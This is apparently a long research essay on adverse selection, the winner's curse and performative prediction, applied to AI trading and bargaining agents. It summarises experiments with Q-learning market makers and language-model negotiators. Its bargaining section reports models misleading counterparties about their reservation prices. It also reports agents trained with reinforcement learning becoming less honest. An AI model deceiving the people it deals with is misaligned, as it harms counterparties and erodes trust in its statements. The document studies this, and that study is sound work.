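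The seller accepts only when the agent has estimated too high. The average error in those cases is 10 × √(2/π), so the agent overpays by about 8 per accepted deal. A random test would show an average error of zero because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but in use, sellers reject offers based on underestimates. A more accurate agent still overpays on average, but by less. With a standard deviation of 5, it would overpay by about 4 per accepted deal.

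The winner's curse in auctions works the same way, although nobody needs to be better informed. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971 to explain why oil companies earned so little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. If every company bid its experts' estimate of a tract's value, with the same errors as before, the winner would overpay by an average of 5.6 with two bidders, 10.3 with four and 13.5 with seven. Thaler counts it as a winner's curse if the winner either loses money or makes less than it expected.

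Experiments have repeatedly produced such losses. In a study by Kagel and Levin that Thaler summarises, small groups of bidders earned about 65% of the profit predicted for rational bidders. Groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction, whereas rational bidders would have made $4.68. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that language models made the same mistake in simulated auctions, where winners lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven.

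The evidence from the oil leases themselves is weaker. One analysis of 1,223 leases from 1954 to 1969 found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another, which used a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, found that the companies made money, but calculated that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have made more by bidding less. There is also evidence that people can learn. Charness and Levin cite work showing that experienced bidders largely avoid the winner's curse in familiar roles but often fall into it in unfamiliar ones.

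An agent can even select its own errors, because when it compares many options and takes the one it rates highest, it will often take one it has overrated. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate on average and learns from randomised data, yet the treatment it recommends achieves nothing. The model errs where there is little data, and the search for the best treatment picks an option there.

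### When a discount is enough

An obvious defence is to offer less than the estimate. The table below shows how this works for the agent whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 when the seller knows the item's value. In one column the item is worth the same to both sides, and in the other it is worth 10 more to the buyer.

| Discount from the estimate | Offers accepted | Gain per deal, same worth to both | Gain per deal, worth 10 more to the buyer |
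|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −8.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 31% | −6.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 16% | −5.3 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 2% | −3.7 | 6.3 |

When both sides value the item equally, a discount makes the losses smaller and rarer but never produces a profit. If the seller accepts an offer 10 below the estimate, the estimate must have been at least 10 too high.

When the buyer values the item more than the seller does, the gain from trade can offset losses from the agent's errors. If the difference in value is 10, a discount of about 3 earns the most per offer, because larger discounts lose too many deals. If the difference is only 5, the agent loses about 3 per deal without a discount. With a discount of 15, it gains about 0.6 per deal, but sellers accept only 7% of its offers.

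Gains from trade are necessary for this, but they aren't always sufficient. Company T is always worth more to A than to its owners, but no offer is profitable on average. A's extra value is half of what the company is worth to its owners, so a lower offer attracts companies on which A has less to gain.

The answer changes if even the worst company has some value. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which the lowest possible value varied. When values ran from 1.50 to 6.00, the best offer was 3.00, twice the minimum. A buyer who ignored what acceptance reveals would offer 3.56, and participants offered even more. But when values ran from 0.50 to 1.00, the best offer was 1.00, which every owner accepts, and participants offered less than 0.81. They overlooked that owners of better companies would accept a higher offer, and a blanket discount would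 have pushed their offers even further below the best one.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. Their traders do not like risk for its own sake, and they start from a Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning that no trade could make one of them better off without making another worse off. Each then receives private information, and they agree on how to interpret such information even if they hold different beliefs about the world. If it is common knowledge that everyone finds a proposed trade acceptable (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), then nobody expects to gain from the trade, and traders who dislike risk do not trade at all.

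To prove this, suppose that once the information arrived, everyone accepted a trade that at least one trader strictly preferred to not trading. They could have agreed beforehand to make this trade whenever that information arrived. That agreement would have improved on the starting allocation, which by assumption nothing could improve.

Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which two people consider a one-dollar bet. The first wins if the outcome is A and the second wins if it is not. Five signals are possible:

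| Signal | Chance of the signal | Chance of A, given the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

The first bettor cannot tell signal 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The second cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. If the signal is 3, the first bettor knows only that it is 3 or 4, puts the chance of A at 67% and wants to bet. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3, puts the chance of A at 33% and also wants to bet. Both expect to profit, although the bet is even.

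A little strategic thought doesn't help the first bettor, who may reason that the second, judging naively, would accept at either signal 3 or signal 4. Acceptance then seems to reveal nothing, so the first bettor goes ahead.

The problem appears only after further reasoning. The second bettor would refuse at signal 1, where A is likely. So if the first bettor knows only that the signal is 1 or 2, the second's acceptance would mean that it is 2, where A is unlikely, and the first should refuse too. By the same reasoning, the second bettor should refuse on learning that the signal is 4 or 5. A first bettor who knows that the signal is 3 or 4 can then infer that the bet will go through only at 3. The odds there are even, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

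The theorem does not rule out trade in real markets because many people have reasons to trade besides information. A retiree who needs cash does not start from a Pareto-optimal allocation, and the retiree's gain from trading can cover a dealer's spread. An agent that deals only with well-informed professionals in something worth the same to everyone has no such source of profit.

### Machine-learning theories of people who respond to a model

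Computer scientists have also developed theories of how people react to a model. One is strategic classification, in which people change their own attributes to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads to improve their children's chances.

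Hardt and colleagues describe a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A Contestant with input x can change it to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses y to maximise f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a Contestant whose original input would be rejected switches to an accepted one if the cost is less than 2. The Jury's score is the share of cases in which f's verdict on y matches the correct verdict on x.

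The Jury can allow for this in advance. Suppose that pupils from homes with at least 50 books do well, and that parents think admission is worth the price of up to 30 extra books. The school should then require 80, because families with fewer than 50 would have to buy more books than they think admission is worth.

This solution assumes that the Jury knows the cost function, that Contestants know the classifier and respond optimally, and that their changes do not affect the correct verdict. According to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), most work in the field also assumes that people adapt as soon as the model changes.

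Performative prediction is broader. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, allow the data to respond to a model in almost any way. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, for example, and so make default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on that distribution:

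PR(θ) = average of the loss ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it generates returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data do not change too much when the model changes. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some amount moves the distribution by at most ε times that amount.

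The company-purchase problem fits this theory. Suppose the agent offers what it predicts a company will be worth to it, then retrains on the companies it has bought. If it offers 60, the companies it buys are worth 45 to it on average, so it next offers 45, then about 34, then 25. Each offer is three-quarters of the previous one, and the agent stops losing money as its offers approach zero.

A stable model can still be a poor one. If values ranged from 1.50 to 6.00, the same agent would settle on an offer of 4.50. The companies it bought would be worth exactly 4.50 on average, so its predictions would be correct, but it would make no profit. An offer of 3.00 would have made money.

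Adverse selection differs from strategic classification because the counterparty need not change anything. A supplier who picks a format that the checker misreads is still sending a real invoice for real goods. Picking that format takes almost no effort, and a higher threshold can't correct for faked attributes when none are faked. The supplier doesn't need to see the model, only to notice which invoices went through. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard theory lets people react to a model's exact parameters, although in most real settings they would see only its predictions.

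The closest machine-learning theory is in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024). In its model, job candidates cannot change their features and decide only whether to apply. A firm screens applicants with a classifier, and those who pass then take a costly test that shows whether they are qualified. The firm publishes the classifier's precision for each group of candidates, meaning the percentage of applicants passing the screening who are qualified. If being hired is worth 1 to a candidate and taking the test costs c, candidates apply when the precision for their group is at least c.

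The firm's measured accuracy on all candidates can then be higher than, lower than or equal to its accuracy on those who apply. This matches the covariance term, which can have either sign. But the firm is the better-informed side here, because the candidates don't know whether they are qualified and see only group averages. This differs from adverse selection, where the side that chooses is better informed.

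### A shift that follows the agent's errors

Formally, this is ordinary distribution shift, in which a model meets different data in use from the data in its test. Completed deals have a different distribution from random cases because selection multiplies the share of each case by a(x)/E[a]. Performative prediction can describe the change too. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, explains that the framework does not specify any mechanism for the shift.

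Ordinary shifts in the data have causes outside the agent. If a new tax rule changes what invoices look like, every checker meets the same new invoices, and developers can test every checker on a fresh sample. When informed suppliers choose which invoices to submit, the shift depends on the agent's errors, so a different agent would meet different invoices.

This can defeat a test on recent data. Suppose the checker's 2% of errors all come from one format, which it always misreads. The developers collect invoices from live use, find the 6.9% error rate and train a new version that reads this format perfectly. The new version has a fault of its own: it always misreads another format, which makes up 1% of ordinary invoices. On the collected invoices it errs only 0.95% of the time, because the informed suppliers were all sending the old format. Once they discover the new fault, its error rate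 in use is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's performative risk the same way, into its loss on the data that the current model generates (here 0.95%) and the change in its loss when the data respond to the new model (here 5 percentage points). Testing on live invoices measured only the first part. At 5.95% in total, the new version still improves on 6.9%, but by much less than the test suggested.

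Selection can also shift more abruptly than the theory of retraining allows. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction relies on assumptions about how smoothly people adapt, while other models are based on what people stand to gain. Suppose a checker misreads 10% of invoices in one format and 9% in another. Informed suppliers use the format with the higher rate. If an update cuts that rate to 8%, they all have a reason to switch, although the checker has barely changed. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if the data can react this strongly. A checker that improves on one format at the expense of the other could alternate between them indefinitely.

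Frequent retraining has another drawback when people adapt slowly. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* shows that if a decision-maker always reacts quickly to the latest data, the model can keep being adjusted to people's behaviour until the outcome converges to the one they would choose if they moved first.

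## Experiments with trading agents

An experiment tests how an agent copes with adverse selection only if the agent's counterparties know more than it does. Researchers have tested trading agents in many markets they call adversarial, but in some of these the adversary only disrupts trading or plants false evidence, and in others the traders only compete.

### Dealers that learn prices by trial and error

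In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two automated market makers quote prices to better-informed clients. Neither market maker started with any knowledge of the asset, the clients or the other market maker.

Each client wants to buy one share, which pays 0 or 4 with equal probability. The client values the share at its payoff plus a private amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. The client knows this total and buys if the lower of the two dealers' prices is no higher than it. If the dealers quote the same price, they split the sale. The payoff is then revealed, each dealer calculates its profit, and the next client arrives to buy a new share with its own payoff. Each run has one million clients, and Colliard and colleagues repeated each setting 1,000 times.

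All of these clients have private reasons to trade, but all are also more likely to buy when the payoff is 4, so they do not divide neatly into informed and uninformed. If a dealer asks 2.3, a test on randomly chosen shares would show a gain of 0.30 per share, because the average share pays 2. But the shares that clients buy at this price pay 2.65 on average, so the dealer loses 0.35 per share. The competitive price, at which a dealer breaks even as in Glosten and Milgrom's model, is 2.68.

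The dealers use Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Each can choose among 139 prices, from 1.1 to 14.9, and keeps a running estimate of the profit that each price brings per client. After quoting a price, it updates the estimate for that price:

new estimate = 0.01 × profit from this client + 0.99 × old estimate.

Suppose both dealers ask 5, and one of them estimates that this price earns 0.30. If the client buys and the share pays 4, the dealers split the profit of 1, so each earns 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.302. If the client buys and the share pays nothing, each dealer earns 2.5 and the estimate rises to 0.322. If the client doesn't buy, the dealers earn nothing and the estimate falls to 0.297. The estimates for the other 138 prices stay the same.

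Most of the time the program quotes the price with the highest estimate. It also tries prices at random, with a probability that falls from about 45% at the 10,000th client to 0.03% at the 100,000th. On average it makes 12,500 of these random choices, or about 90 for each price.

### Why the dealers adapted

In the main setting, the two dealers matched each other's final price in all 1,000 runs. That price averaged 4.97 across runs and was always above the competitive price, so the dealers did not lose money to their better-informed clients. At a price of 5, they make about 2.1 on each share sold.

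To test whether the dealer programs were responding to adverse selection, Colliard and colleagues built a matching market without it. In this market, a client's valuation depends on a separate random draw instead of the payoff of the share for sale. Clients are just as likely to buy at any given price as in the original market, but dealers learn nothing about the share from a purchase, and the competitive price is 2. The dealers charged less in this market than in the one with adverse selection, which shows that they had adapted to adverse selection. They also made money on average at every size of private amount tested, including one so small that clients would hardly ever buy a share that would pay nothing.

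The dealer programs adapted because they learned from the profits on trades that clients chose to make. In the notation of the covariance identity, a dealer's estimate for each price approaches E[g × a] rather than E[g], which is what an i.i.d. test estimates, so it includes the effect of clients' choices. The program needs no model of what its clients know or of why a low price does badly.

The experiment makes this kind of learning easy. Dealers learn their payoff after every trade, the mix of clients stays the same throughout training, and no client returns to exploit what the dealers have learned. Even so, the average price took about 20,000 clients to settle, and mistakes during training were expensive. A dealer who wins the client with the lowest price, 1.1, loses about 0.8 per client on average. An agent that negotiates a few dozen contracts a year, and finds out much later which were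 bad, could not learn this way.

Colliard and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which informed traders used Q-learning in a market like Kyle's. In noisier markets, those traders placed smaller orders and made larger average profits.

### Why they charged too much

A dealer that cut its price from 5 to 4.9 would win every sale and nearly double its expected profit per client, from 0.30 to 0.59. The programs failed to learn this because profit varies so much from client to client. At 4.9, the dealer makes nothing if the client doesn't buy, 0.9 if the share pays 4, and 4.9 if it pays nothing. The standard deviation is about 1.3, so a few unlucky results can make the cut look like a mistake. By the time prices have fallen this far, the programs have almost stopped trying alternatives.

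The rival's changing prices also make learning harder. When Colliard and colleagues fixed one dealer's price at 5, the other usually learned to charge 4.9, although its average price reached that level only after about 46,000 clients.

Without adverse selection, the dealers charged less, but their prices were further above break-even, so they made more on each share. When purchases are unrelated to the payoff, a dealer more often makes a large profit on a share that turns out to be worthless, which raises the standard deviation of its profit from 1.3 to 1.7. This variation makes it harder for dealers to learn that undercutting is profitable, so they compete less on price.

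The programs could not see earlier prices, so they could not have colluded to keep prices high by threatening to punish any rival that cut its price. Prices came closer to the competitive level when more dealers took part or when the programs never stopped experimenting. The mark-up is extra profit for the dealers' owners. It also makes the test easier to pass, because a dealer with a margin of 2.1 per share can misjudge adverse selection badly and still make money.

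### Prices that rise but do not fall

After the first million clients, Colliard and colleagues changed the gap between the two possible payoffs for the next 1,000 clients. A wider gap makes adverse selection worse because clients' private information is worth more. The table compares the dealers' prices with the break-even prices that the model's formula gives when the average payoff stays at 2.

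| Gap between the payoffs | Break-even price | Dealers' average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | about 5 |
| 4 (before the change) | 2.68 | about 5 |
| 7 | 4.30 | just under 6 |

The dealers raised their prices within a few hundred clients when the gap widened, but left them unchanged when it narrowed. By then the programs had almost stopped experimenting, though they still updated the estimate for whatever price they were charging. After 100 clients, results since the change make up 63% of that estimate. If profits have dropped, another price soon has a higher estimate and the dealer switches to it. If profits have risen, the estimate for the current price rises too, so the dealer keeps charging it and never finds out that a lower price would now win more business.

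With the wider gap, the dealers would still have made about 0.6 per share at a price of 5, so they didn't need the increase to avoid a loss. They raised their price because the old one had become less profitable, and Colliard and colleagues expect the same response to other changes that reduce profits. An owner who sees such an agent raise its prices therefore can't conclude that it has detected informed customers.

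In another version, two clients ask in turn for the same share before its payoff is revealed, so the dealers can learn from the first client's decision. If the first client buys, the competitive price rises from 2.8 to 3.4. The programs overreacted, raising their price from 4.80 to 5.80. If the first client did not buy, they barely changed their prices, although the competitive price falls. They had less practice with second clients because they had to learn separate prices for each outcome of the first sale. Prices were least competitive in the situations that came up least often in training.

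### An adversary that never trades

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025), one market maker that had never trained with an adversary earned an average of 539 in a market that an adversary controlled, compared with 437 in an ordinary market.

But this adversary is not an informed counterparty. It controls only how much the price fluctuates and how often orders arrive, and it does not trade or know where the price is going. The orders also carry no information about future prices, because the simulation splits each batch as evenly as it can between purchases and sales, whatever the price does next. The dealers see the current market price and quote around it, so no customer knows the value better than they do.

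The extra profit probably came from extra orders. The adversary had learned to hurt a different dealer, one with a fixed quoting rule, and could set the order arrival rate anywhere from 300 to 500, compared with 400 in the ordinary market. Under the adversary, the number of periods in which the dealer made no trades fell from 27 to 17, while its quotes hardly changed. Its profit rose 23%, and that of another market maker, which had trained with the adversary, rose 24%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dealer became somewhat more robust by training alongside this market maker, but a busier market would explain both gains more simply.

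Competition reduced profit far more. The dealer that had trained with the adversary earned 506 when it had the ordinary market to itself, but only 81 against a rival trained to minimise its profit. The rival quoted closer to the market price and took 84% of the trades. Neither the rival nor the customers had private information. If some customers had been informed, the rival's narrow quotes would also have exposed it to losses.

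### False signals and unreliable sources

Other researchers have altered the data that an agent sees. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on financial tasks that included simulated trading on past cryptocurrency prices. The models traded on the true prices and on three altered versions. One version had random noise and bursts of trading volume, and another had false breakouts, in which the price seems to leave its usual range. The third had false signals aimed at popular trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one.

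Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 on all four versions. Yuan and colleagues think these models either hardly traded or bought and held, which would leave few decisions for the manipulation to affect. The other five traded actively and averaged between 45 and 52. One of them, Gemma3-27B, fell from 62.7 on the true prices to 34.2 when there was noise. GPT-4o scored higher with the false signals (49.1) than without them (43.1). There were only six cryptocurrency tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

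The counterparties in these trades did not know what the price would do next, so the scores are not evidence about adverse selection. They do illustrate a problem with scoring any trading agent only on its losses. An agent that never trades would get a perfect score, and so would a dealer whose spread is so wide that nobody trades with it.

In *When Hallucination Costs Millions*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can find the truth about cryptocurrencies among false and misleading claims. Their benchmark, CAIA, has 178 research questions with checkable answers, such as how many tokens a platform launched in a given month. They tested 17 models with and without 23 tools, including web search and direct access to blockchain records. No model got more than 28% right without tools, while the best model with tools, GPT-5, got 67.4%. Sixteen people from university blockchain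 clubs and blockchain startups averaged 80% on a tenth of the questions.

Google and Twitter searches made up 55.5% of the models' tool calls, although the blockchain tools offered more reliable data. All 17 models got the question about token launches wrong, when one call to the right tool would have answered it. Their searches returned both outdated blog posts and deliberate misinformation. The low scores therefore reflect poor choice of sources as well as deception, and Dai and colleagues do not measure the two separately.

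These agents answered questions and did not trade, so the benchmark tests how they handle fabricated evidence more than how they handle adverse selection. The fabrications were also not tailored to these agents. The models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### What language models infer from other traders

A dealer with informed customers must infer what they know from their trades. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tests this ability in a prediction market. Three language-model traders take turns trading shares that pay 1 if the answer to a question is Yes and 0 if it is No. They trade with an automated market maker, whose price moves with every order. The answer depends on three signals, each equally likely to be Yes or No. No trader sees all three signals, but together the traders have enough information to determine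 the answer.

In the easiest setting, each trader sees one of three signals, and the answer is Yes if at least two of them are Yes. All three are Yes. The first trader knows that the answer is Yes unless both of the other signals are No, so the probability of Yes is 75% and it should trade until the price is 0.75. If the first signal had been No, the price would have been 0.25. The second trader can therefore infer the first signal from the price, combine it with the second, and move the price to 1.

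The hardest setting reverses what the traders can see, so the first trader sees every signal except the first, the second sees every signal except the second, and so on. The answer is Yes only if exactly two signals are Yes. All three signals are again Yes, so the correct answer is No. The first trader sees two Yes signals, cannot tell whether the first signal is also Yes, and sets the price at 0.5. The second trader is equally unsure and leaves the price unchanged.

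The third trader can work out the answer by asking what would have happened if the third signal were No:

- If the second signal had been No as well, the first trader would have known that the answer was No and set the price at 0.
- The first trader set it at 0.5 instead, so the second trader could have inferred that the second signal was Yes.
- The second trader could also see that the first signal was Yes. Exactly two signals would then have been Yes, and the second trader would have moved the price to 1.

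The price stayed at 0.5, so the third signal must be Yes, and the third trader should push the price to 0.

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models. The final price in the median market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 100% in the two easier settings, 73% in a harder one and 50% in the hardest. In April, newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did better in every setting except the hardest. There, they more often left the price near 0.5, where the earlier models' prices had strongly favoured the wrong answer. A dealer loses less money with a price near 0.5 than with one that strongly favours the wrong answer. People have similar trouble in comparable experiments, where most manage no more than two steps of such reasoning.

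Each trader in this market knows something about the asset's value that the others do not, so this experiment comes closest of these language-model experiments to testing adverse selection. A trader's profits rose with the general capability of its own model and fell with the average capability of the group. Galanis also cites an experiment by Saxena and colleagues in which advanced models adapted to less sophisticated traders and exploited them.

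A formula acted as the market maker, so the language models did not have to set a bid and an ask. They had to learn from informed trades, but did not have to charge for the risk of trading with better-informed counterparties. Telling the models which features of earlier markets had affected accuracy and profits did not make prices more accurate. In Colliard's experiment, by contrast, the dealers learned from their own profits across a million clients.

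In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) studied a double auction, in which buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their asks until the two meet. Copies of one model played 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each with a reservation price between $0.75 and $3.25. These values were private, so the traders had nothing to learn from one another about what a unit was worth to them, and there was no adverse selection. In theory, six units should change hands in each round, at a price of $2.

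Human traders came close to this in a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. By the fifth round, the standard deviation of their prices around $2 was only 3.5% of that price, compared with 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, also captured the most surplus, 91% of the total available in the last round, while GPT-5.4 never captured more than 67%. GPT-5.4 traders tended to improve their offers by a cent at a time and wait for the gap to close, and many rounds ended before all the profitable trades had been made. The limit of 300 turns per round contributed to this, and Struski and colleagues accept that more time might have produced more trades.

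GPT-5.4 also reacted strangely to opening offers. If a seller made the first offer of the experiment, buyers almost always opened with a bid at exactly their reservation price, which would leave them no profit. Sellers did the same when a buyer went first. They could have opened with a price more favorable to themselves and conceded later. The first offer changed their prices even though it contained no information about what a unit was worth to them. An evaluator who saw only that change could mistake it for the kind of inference that Galanis tested.

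## Experiments in bargaining when one side knows more

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested five language models in *Used Car Salesbots?* and found that, with all five, the bargainer who knew less took more than half of the surplus. Knowing the other side's reservation price should be an advantage, so this result challenges the expectation that AI agents will lose to better-informed counterparties.

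### How the less-informed side came out ahead

Two copies of the same model, one as buyer and one as seller, haggled over everyday goods such as rice, salt and bottled water. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. If six rounds passed without a deal, neither side gained anything.

The seller's reservation price for a kilogram of rice lay between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. An informed agent knew both exact prices, while an uninformed agent knew its own price and the range for the other side. Each model played 80 negotiations in each of four conditions: both sides informed, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither.

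According to the theory that Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite, an informed side should be able to take most of the surplus, for instance with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. That theory assumes slightly different rules, so it is only a rough benchmark, but the results for every model were in the opposite direction.

| Model | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, only seller informed | Seller's share, both informed | Seller's share, only buyer informed |
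|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 50% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 43% | 64% |

Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal. Qwen3.5-9B's uninformed buyers had the smallest advantage, doing hardly better than buyers who knew everything.

The agents' offers help explain this. Suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55. The next table converts the average offers across all five models into prices for this case.

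| | Buyer's first bid | Buyer's last bid | Seller's first ask | Seller's last ask | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both informed | $1.76 | $2.08 | $2.44 | $2.06 | $2.07 |
| Only seller informed | $1.39 | $1.97 | $2.39 | $1.94 | $1.96 |

The uninformed buyer usually opens with a bid that the seller could never accept. About two-thirds of uninformed agents did this, compared with 5% to 7% of agents when both sides were informed. The uninformed buyer then concedes more than an informed one would, but still finishes ahead because it started so low. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. Here, the buyer's ignorance lets it sincerely make a demand that an informed buyer would know was impossible.

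The informed seller could hold out for a price close to $2.55, but it concedes more than it does when the buyer is also informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that a model that knows a good deal is available settles for it too readily. They also cite an experiment by Cosentino and colleagues in which language models understood their opponents accurately but failed to use that understanding to win concessions.

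*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which bold opening offers also worked well. Neither side knew the other's limit. The most successful model opened far above its cost when selling, then conceded in measured steps. It achieved the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of deals.

### Misleading messages

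Informed agents in the rice experiment tried to mislead their opponents but gained little by it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate each informed agent's honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side against the agent's own interest. The averages ranged from 1.0 to 1.3, where 1 means misleading but not strictly false. On a similar scale for credulity, uninformed agents averaged 2.3 to 2.7, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

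These scores, unlike the price results, depend on the judge. A second model, GLM 5.2, gave informed agents averages between 0.9 and 1.7. One of the researchers also scored 20 negotiations by hand and matched GPT-5.2's rating exactly only 27% of the time. Both models still rated Claude Opus 4.7 the least honest of the five.

A seller could gain by lying about its limit. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could have sold a loaf of bread for as little as $1.32 but told the buyer it could not go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30, which gave the seller about three-quarters of the surplus.

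On the whole, though, talking did not help the informed side. When GPT-5.2 agents could exchange only prices, uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage, which means informed sellers did better without talking. The advantage of uninformed sellers barely changed.

### Training an agent for profit

None of the five models was trained specifically for this game. To see what such training would change, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a reward. The reward was the share of the surplus it won, or zero without a deal. They trained it as a buyer against an untrained seller and, separately, as a seller against an untrained buyer, using two algorithms for each role. The model in training knew both sides' limits, while its opponent knew only its own.

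In that condition, the trained buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus. The trained sellers raised it by 35% with one algorithm and 47% with the other. With the second algorithm, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers, who had kept 63% of the surplus against an untrained seller, lost money on average. The tougher seller's deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points.

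The trained agents became less honest, although the reward did not depend on honesty. Honesty scores in the training condition fell by about 0.35 for buyers and by 0.44 or 0.72 for sellers, depending on the algorithm.

Results in other conditions show how much the trained agents relied on knowing the other side's limit. With one algorithm, the trained buyer lowered the price by 31% to 45% of the surplus when it knew the seller's limit but by only about 20% when it did not, so it had learned to use that information. The seller trained with the same algorithm raised the price by 33% to 48% whether or not it knew the buyer's limit, so it had mainly become a tougher bargainer.

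The agent from the other algorithm rarely closed deals without conversation. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues blocked messages in the condition where only the buyer was informed, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%.

Training one model to play both roles against itself also produced an uneven split. Sellers gained at buyers' expense, and fewer negotiations succeeded. In one condition, the share of the available surplus that the two sides captured together fell from 90% before training to 83% after.

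### Hidden limits and hidden quality

In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the hidden fact is how little the seller would accept for the rice. This is a private value with no bearing on what the rice is worth to the buyer, so the experiment contains no lemons, despite the paper's title. The ranges for the buyer's and seller's limits never overlap, so a deal is always worth making, and even an uninformed agent can work this out from its own limit and the other side's range.

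A low opening bid is a good tactic for a buyer agent that knows little, because it can raise the bid in the next round if it started too low. Refusing to raise a low offer would not help in the company-purchase problem, where only the owners of less valuable companies accept a lower offer.

An uninformed rice buyer cannot lose money if it stays within its own limit, so the experiment measures bargaining power and does not test adverse selection over quality.

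### Who makes the offer

Even when the values are private, the informed side can do better. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, while varying what each agent knew. In their bargaining game, a buyer and a seller take turns. In the shortest version, one side makes a single offer, which the other accepts or rejects.

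When the seller made that offer, knowing the buyer's limit increased sellers' average gains in all ten models. When the buyer made it, knowing the limit did not help sellers in nine of the ten. A seller who can only accept or reject an offer needs to know just its own cost. The comparison is slightly uneven because in the baseline both sides knew whether a profitable price existed, while an uninformed buyer did not.

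The informed agents in the rice experiment had up to six rounds to bargain and made concessions along the way, which an agent with only one offer cannot do. This may explain why knowledge helped in one experiment and not in the other, though the models and the other rules also differed.

The order of play also mattered when both sides knew both limits. With one offer and one answer, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus in their deals if they made the offer and 0.4% if they answered it. With six messages, they took 74.5% if they went first and 32.6% if they went second. Longer negotiations helped Grok 4.7 buyers less, and sellers who went first still took 98.7% of the surplus with six messages.

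### When everyone knows too much

Erdogan and colleagues also ran a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader submitted one price and could not revise it. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

With coarse disclosure, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost, and full disclosure added the exact figures. Full disclosure reduced the total gains from trade for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table shows five of the nine, with gains as a percentage of the maximum available.

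| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

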